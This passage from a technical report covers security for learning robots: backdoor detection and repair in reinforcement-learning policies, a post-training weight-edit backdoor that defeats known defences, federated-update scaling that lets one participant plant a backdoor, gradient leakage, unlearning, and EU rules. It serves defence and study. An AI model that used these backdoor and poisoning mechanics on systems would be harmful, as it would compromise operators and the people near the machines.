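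These results assume that the buyer has a clean environment that gives true rewards, which for the warehouse means a good simulator or a fenced-off aisle. They also assume that the policy is well trained, because a mediocre one has less performance to lose. Finally, the buyer needs the value network, which estimates future reward. A supplier may not include it, because a robot with a trained policy network doesn't need it to choose actions.

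#### Opponents and unusual behaviour

Some triggers are sequences of moves by another agent. For two-player games, *PolicyCleanse* (Guo et al., 2023) looks for moves that make the agent's accumulated reward drop noticeably a few steps later, then trains the agent to unlearn its response to them. The repaired agents won at least 3% more often than those repaired by earlier methods. The 2022 preprint acknowledges that an attacker who adapts to the method can weaken it, but argues that adapting also makes the backdoor less effective and easier to notice.

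A test based on falling rewards can miss a backdoor that leaves the rewards looking normal. Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *BehaviorGuard*, instead monitor the probabilities the policy gives to its actions. At each step they calculate

$$\text{drift} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_k \left(\frac{p_k - \mu_k}{\sigma_k}\right)^2,$$

where $p_k$ is the current probability of action $k$, and $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are its mean and standard deviation in clean runs. If a robot normally turns left with a probability of 0.25, give or take 0.05, a probability of 0.45 is four standard deviations away and adds 8 to the drift. Yu and colleagues found that backdoored policies in single-agent games drifted more than clean ones even without the trigger.

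The alarm threshold is the 95th percentile of scores from clean runs, so about one clean run in 20 will set it off. A firm with ten warehouse robots that each make 20 runs a day would get about ten false alarms a day. The firm also needs clean runs for comparison, which are hard to get if its only policy is the one under suspicion.

When the drift stays high for several steps, BehaviorGuard can replace the robot's action with the most common action at that time step in earlier clean runs. This avoids retraining, but the replacement doesn't depend on what the robot currently sees. That may work in a game that unfolds much the same way each time, but a warehouse robot that repeats its usual fortieth action from an unusual position could hit a shelf.

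### InfrectroRL: a backdoor added after training

InfrectroRL, the attack by Vyas and colleagues that edits a finished policy's weights, requires no training data and takes only minutes of computing. In six Atari games, the altered agents took the attacker's chosen action at least 99% of the time when the trigger appeared. Without the trigger, they kept 85–100% of a clean agent's performance.

Vyas and colleagues tried to repair these agents with BIRD and with SHINE, a later method that also reconstructs the trigger and retrains the policy. For comparison, they repaired agents that had learned a backdoor during training through the TrojDRL attack. The table shows the average scores afterwards.

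| Game | Repair method | TrojDRL backdoor | InfrectroRL backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | BIRD | 20.0 | −19.9 |
| Pong | SHINE | 20.9 | −20.4 |
| Breakout | BIRD | 275 | 17 |
| Breakout | SHINE | 330 | 5 |
| Space Invaders | BIRD | 548 | 264 |
| Space Invaders | SHINE | 545 | 190 |

Both methods repaired the TrojDRL agents and failed on the others. BIRD came closest to succeeding on those in Space Invaders, where individual scores ranged from 115 to 620 and a clean agent averages about 600. Vyas and colleagues attribute the failures to the defences' focus on finding triggers in the observations, and think that examining activity inside the network is more promising. BIRD also relies on false rewards having distorted the agent's expectations, which is a weakness here because InfrectroRL never uses them.

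A clean result from BIRD or SHINE is therefore weak evidence that a policy is safe. A positive result can be much stronger evidence, because it can produce a pattern that anyone can test. If a robot stops whenever a certain patch appears and works normally otherwise, a court can see this for itself without shadow policies or significance levels.

Even a confirmed backdoor doesn't prove that anyone altered the training data, since InfrectroRL can plant one without touching the data. If the firm trained the policy itself and signed the file straight away, a failed signature check would reveal a later edit. If the signature is still valid, the firm can retrain on the same records with a freshly verified copy of the code. If the backdoor returns, it probably came from the records. If it doesn't, the old code is the most likely source, though a second training run can also fail to learn a backdoor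 by chance.

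## What changes when a deployed agent keeps collecting data?

A firm can retrain on the same records only if it has kept a fixed copy, but many agents keep learning from new data after deployment. Suppose the warehouse firm leases its ten robots to other companies. The robots send their transitions back over the internet, the firm trains an improved policy on them, and every robot installs it. The firm no longer controls the buildings where its training data are collected, or the people in them. Somebody with a grudge could leave a printed patch on an aisle floor for a month, or scan the same box all afternoon, and the firm would train the next policy on the robots' records of it.

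Accidental errors in the data can also sustain themselves. If a few falsely recorded collisions teach the robots to avoid an aisle, the robots stop collecting the records that would show it was safe. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) describes such feedback loops as one reason new data drift away from the original training data. Another is a change of equipment, such as a new X-ray machine that produces different-looking images of the same patients. A new camera on a robot would have a similar effect, so the firm should check its maintenance log before treating a sudden shift as an attack.

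Slowing the loop down is a sensible precaution. The firm can hold new records in a separate store until it has checked them, and run a new policy on one robot for a few days before giving it to the other nine. The trial would probably reveal a policy that had got worse, but not a backdoor.

### Keys in stolen devices

Someone who steals a leased robot can take it apart to look for its signing key. Storing the key in a secure chip, like the hardware modules described earlier, makes it much harder to copy.

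Such chips aren't perfect. McDaniel and Koushanfar, in *Secure and Trustworthy Computing 2.0 Vision Statement* (2023), warn that the lack of rigorous guarantees from hardware severely limits how secure a system can be. The firm should give every robot a different key, so that a thief who defeats one robot's chip can impersonate only that robot.

The firm also has to be able to revoke a key. The buffer keeps a list of revoked certificates and checks it whenever a batch arrives, which works even if the stolen robot is switched off. But a thief who has the robot can still make it sign false records dated before the theft. The firm should therefore reject every record that arrives from the robot after it was last known to be secure, whatever the record's date, though this may discard some genuine records.

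The images stored on the robot need different treatment, because if the robot can decrypt its own recordings, a thief who steals it can too. The robot can encrypt each batch with a fresh key, encrypt that key with the firm's public key, and delete the unencrypted key, so that only the firm can read the batch. A thief would still get the images in the unfinished batch and the policy, which the robot must be able to read to drive.

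### How much delay a robot can tolerate

An extra second per update only slows down training, but a deployed robot that brakes a second late may hit somebody. A reasonable limit for choosing where to steer is 100 milliseconds, in which a robot moving at 1.5 metres per second travels 15 cm. The controllers inside its motors typically run about a thousand times a second, so they have about one millisecond per cycle. An agent that recommends insulin doses may have minutes to make each recommendation.

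The table compares the two robot limits with the delay that each protection would add to one decision. The encryption and GPU figures are scaled from the measurements given earlier, and the encryption figure assumes that a robot's weaker processor runs at a hundredth of the server's speed. The homomorphic figure assumes that a policy that normally takes one millisecond runs 10,000 times slower, following the earlier rule of thumb. The remaining figures are assumptions.

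| Protection | Added delay | Within 100 ms? | Within 1 ms? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypting one 7 KB transition | 0.05 ms | Yes | Yes |
| Confidential GPU, 10 commands | 0.12 ms | Yes | Yes |
| Asking a cloud server for the action | 40 ms | Usually | No |
| Signing every action in a secure chip | 50 ms | Yes, using half the time | No |
| Secret sharing, 30 rounds of messages | 300 ms | No | No |
| Homomorphic encryption | 10 seconds | No | No |

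The worst delay matters more than the average because the robot may be moving while it waits. A cloud server that usually answers in 40 milliseconds may occasionally take a second. The firm can avoid most of this delay by keeping security work out of the control loop. The robot chooses its action from the unencrypted camera image, and a separate program encrypts and signs the record afterwards. At one transition a second, a batch of 256 takes over four minutes to fill, so taking 50 milliseconds to sign it adds little delay. The robot can check the signature on a new policy while parked.

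Homomorphic encryption and secret sharing are therefore poor choices for steering robots. For the insulin agent, ten seconds might be acceptable.

### When the connection fails

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, which sets safety requirements for machines sold there, says that losing or regaining a network connection must not create a hazard. Remote-controlled machines must also stop automatically if an expected validation signal doesn't arrive within a specified time. Stopping is safe, but it means somebody with a radio jammer could shut down a warehouse. The leased robots avoid this problem by steering themselves, but the operator must still decide what to do with the data.

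They could store the records, drop them, or send them by some route that skips the usual checks.

Storing records while offline is the best choice for the warehouse, because a robot records about 610 MB a day and a 64 GB memory card would last for three months. A car with several high-resolution cameras produces far more and may have to drop some records. If it drops everything it records while offline, the training data will contain nothing from tunnels or remote roads, where the policy may need the most practice. It is better to keep a random sample from the whole outage, along with any collisions and near misses. The numbers on the signed batches will show the gap, so an attacker can't use a jammer to remove chosen places from the training data unnoticed.

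The earlier limit of one transition a second stops a hijacked robot from flooding the buffer, but it would also stop an uncompromised robot from ever clearing the backlog it stored during an outage, because it still records one new transition a second. If the firm raises the limit after outages, an attacker can fake one and upload invented records from a hijacked robot. Ten hours of invented backlog would be 36,000 transitions, more than the 20,000 altered states in the Atari backdoor attack. The firm should keep any backlog in the separate store until it has checked the claimed outage against the warehouse's own network logs.

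Records without a valid signature should also be held back from training or discarded. Training on them whenever the signature service is down would give attackers a reason to disable it.

### Federated reinforcement learning

The robots could also keep their images and send only what they have learned. In federated reinforcement learning, each robot trains its own copy of the policy on its own transitions and sends the server the resulting change to the network's weights. The server averages the changes from all $K$ robots and sends the new policy back:

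$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Delta_k.$$

Lei and colleagues list this among the defences for private data and cite a system that protects data on edge devices (phones, sensors and other equipment outside the data centre). A customer might accept robots on these terms even if it would never allow pictures of its shelves to leave the building.

Federated learning doesn't necessarily reduce network traffic. The original DQN has about 680,000 weights, so one uncompressed update is 2.7 MB, the same size as six and a half minutes of raw transitions. A robot that sent an update every minute would therefore send more data than one that uploaded all its raw transitions. Each robot also needs a processor that can train a neural network.

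#### What an update reveals

The update can contain the data in another form. Take one unit in a fully connected first layer, which multiplies the inputs $x$ by weights $w$ and adds a number $b$, called the bias. If $g$ measures how strongly the error depends on the unit's output, the gradients for a single training record are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = g\,x, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b} = g.$$

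Dividing the values for the weights by the value for the bias gives $x$ exactly. For example, if three pixels have brightnesses of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5 and $g$ is −0.4, the robot sends −0.08, −0.36 and −0.2 for the weights and −0.4 for the bias. The server recovers the brightnesses by dividing each of the first three numbers by −0.4.

An update from a single DQN transition also reveals the action, because only the output unit for that action has a nonzero gradient. The gradient of that unit's bias reveals the gap between the target and the network's estimate. A server that has recovered the next image can calculate the rest of the target and solve for the reward.

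Training data is harder to recover from real updates, because DQN's first layer isn't fully connected and a robot would normally combine many transitions before sending an update. Zhu, Liu and Han showed in *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (2019) that an attacker can often recover data even without a fully connected first layer. Their attack starts with a random image, calculates the gradient it would produce, and adjusts the image until that gradient matches the one received. It recovered images almost pixel for pixel from batches of up to eight. The experiments used networks that classified images or processed text, so they don't establish how much data leaks from a reinforcement learning update that combines hundreds of transitions.

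The robots can use secure aggregation to hide their individual updates. For every pair of robots, one adds a random number to each weight's change and the other subtracts the same number. The random numbers cancel out in the total, which is all the server can read. Each robot can also add noise for differential privacy, but with only ten robots to average over, the noise would damage the policy much more than with a million phones.

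#### How one robot can outvote nine

Suppose nine honest robots each want to raise a weight by 0.01, and an attacker who controls the tenth wants it to fall by 0.05. The attacker sends a change of −0.59, and the average is

$$\frac{9 \times 0.01 - 0.59}{10} = -0.05.$$

Bagdasaryan and colleagues used this kind of scaling in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018). A single attacker taking part in one round of training could make the shared model respond to a backdoor every time. The models were image classifiers and word predictors, but averaging works the same way for a policy.

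The server can cap the size of each change. With a cap of 0.02, the attacker can only reduce the average from 0.01 to 0.007. Using the median instead of the average would keep the result at 0.01. Neither method stops an attacker who makes small, ordinary-looking changes over many rounds. With the median, if one robot works in a cold store and the others don't, its honest updates will look like outliers, and the shared policy may never learn to drive on ice.

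In *Fault-Tolerant Federated Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantee* (2021), Fan and colleagues proved that their method for filtering updates still reaches a good policy if fewer than half of the agents are faulty or malicious. In simulated control tasks with three bad agents out of ten, it kept learning while methods that averaged all the agents' updates did badly. The bad agents sent random noise, acted at random or reversed their updates. These attacks are all easier to notice than a careful backdoor.

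Secure aggregation makes filtering much harder because the server can't read individual updates to cap or compare them. A firm has to decide whether exposing too much data to its own server is a greater risk than a hijacked robot. The warehouse firm already trusts itself with the images, so it would probably do better to collect the raw transitions and check them. Privacy may matter more for robots in hospitals or private homes.

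### Making a trained agent forget

A worker who appears in the images may ask the firm to delete them. Finding every copy is tedious, and it is easy to miss one on a deployed robot. A robot that was offline during the deletion may upload the same images a week later, so the firm should keep a list of deleted record numbers and reject any uploads that match it.

Deleting the images doesn't change the policy, which has already learned from them. The surest way to remove their influence is to train a new policy from scratch on the remaining data. If the firm splits its data into ten parts and trains a separate policy on each, it has to retrain only the policy that used the deleted records, which takes about a tenth of the computation. The robots then have to combine the decisions of ten policies, each trained on less data. When the agent collects its own data, the deleted records still have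 a slight influence even after full retraining, because they affected where the robots went next and therefore what data they collected.

The unlearning method *TrajDeleter* adjusts the existing policy in two phases. It needs both the trajectories to forget, $D_f$, and the remaining data, $D_m$, so the firm must run it before erasing anything.

1. **Forgetting.** Training changes the policy $\pi'$ to raise its expected future reward in states from the remaining data and lower it in states from the deleted trajectories. It maximizes

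$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D_m}\big[Q^{\pi'}(s,\pi'(s))\big] - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D_f}\big[Q^{\pi'}(s,\pi'(s))\big],$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the forgetting. Without the first term, the agent's performance tends to collapse everywhere.

2. **Convergence training.** Pushing in two directions at once can make training unstable, so this phase brings the value estimates for the remaining data back towards those of the original agent.

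The experiments covered six offline algorithms on the Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d robots. The method removed 92.7%, 99.5% and 90.5% of the targeted trajectories on the three tasks, in about 1.5% of the time retraining would take. If the warehouse's full training run takes two weeks, unlearning would take about five hours. The agents' scores differed from those of retrained agents by 0.9% to 2.2%.

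The removal rates may overstate how much the agent forgot. They come from TrajAuditor, a faster test related to ORL-Auditor. It makes shadow agents by training the original agent a little further on all the data, then checks whether the unlearned agent's expected rewards along a deleted trajectory are outliers compared with the shadow agents'. But the forgetting phase directly lowers those expected rewards, so an agent could pass by predicting low rewards in the trajectory's states while still holding information about those states.

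An agent that never saw a trajectory doesn't necessarily do badly in the states it covers, because it may have learned from similar ones. If a worker asks the firm to delete a recording from aisle 7, the robots should still be able to drive down aisle 7. A stronger test would compare the unlearned agent with fully retrained ones on the deleted states. If the unlearned agent behaves unusually poorly in those states, an attacker could even infer what the firm deleted.

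### What European law requires

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires "high-risk" systems to resist unauthorized attempts to alter their behaviour. Where appropriate, providers must have measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, and attacks on confidentiality. If a system keeps learning after its release, its provider must also reduce the risk of biased outputs feeding back into its inputs. The article doesn't prescribe encryption or any other method.

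The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify dangerous situations and substantial modifications, and help monitor the system in use. A firm could comply without logging where each training record came from, so compliance doesn't guarantee a full provenance record.

These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them from August 2026 because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The new dates are fixed regardless of when the standards appear, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

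| Rules | Date |
|---|---|
| Data protection law | Already applies |
| Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027 |
| AI Act duties for listed uses, such as recruitment, workforce management and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts | 2 August 2028 |
| AI requirements to be added to the Machinery Regulation | By 2 August 2028 |

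A high-risk system already on the market before the regulation's requirements apply to it is generally exempt until its design changes significantly. The regulation does not make clear whether retraining an agent's policy every week counts as such a change. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same.

#### Which rules apply to the robots

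The 2026 regulation also exempted machinery from the AI Act's direct high-risk duties. Eurogip, a French workplace safety body, explains that a manufacturer should therefore not need a separate assessment under the AI Act. Instead, the European Commission must add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation. The insulin agent stays under the AI Act if it counts as a medical device. A system that used the robots' cameras to evaluate warehouse workers might also stay under the Act, because workforce management is on its list of high-risk uses.

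The robots will still face security rules from 20 January 2027, when the European Union's Machinery Regulation applies, according to Cristal Standards' *Understand the new Essential Health and Safety Requirements under the Machinery Regulation*. Manufacturers must protect safety-critical software and data against accidental or deliberate corruption. The machine must collect evidence of any intervention in its software, and must prevent changes to its settings or rules during learning if they could create a hazard. For the warehouse, that means putting the speed limit and the emergency stop in separate software that retraining cannot alter.

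A machine must be able to keep its log of safety-software versions and interventions for five years after each upload. If it behaves autonomously and its behaviour can evolve, it must also keep data on the decisions of its software-based safety systems for a year. Both sets of records are only for demonstrating compliance when an authority asks, so the firm should store them apart from the replay buffer and not train on them.

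#### Data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies whether or not the AI Act classes a system as high-risk. A trajectory is personal data if it relates to an identifiable person, as a patient's treatment record or a video of a recognizable worker does. The firm needs a legal basis for keeping such data, and can't keep it indefinitely just because it might help train a future policy. Having the robot blur faces before the images leave the building would remove much of the problem, though a colleague may still recognize somebody from the time and place.

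People can ask for their data to be erased, with exceptions such as records the law requires a firm to keep. If a worker makes such a request, the firm might therefore delete that worker's images from the replay buffer but keep some of the safety log for its full one-year retention period.

The law is less settled on whether the firm must also change the policy. The European Data Protection Board advised in December 2024 that regulators should judge case by case whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous. Successful membership inference would be evidence that it is not. *TrajDeleter* acknowledges that approximate unlearning may not satisfy the law, so a firm that expects many deletion requests should keep the data, code and settings it would need to retrain from scratch.
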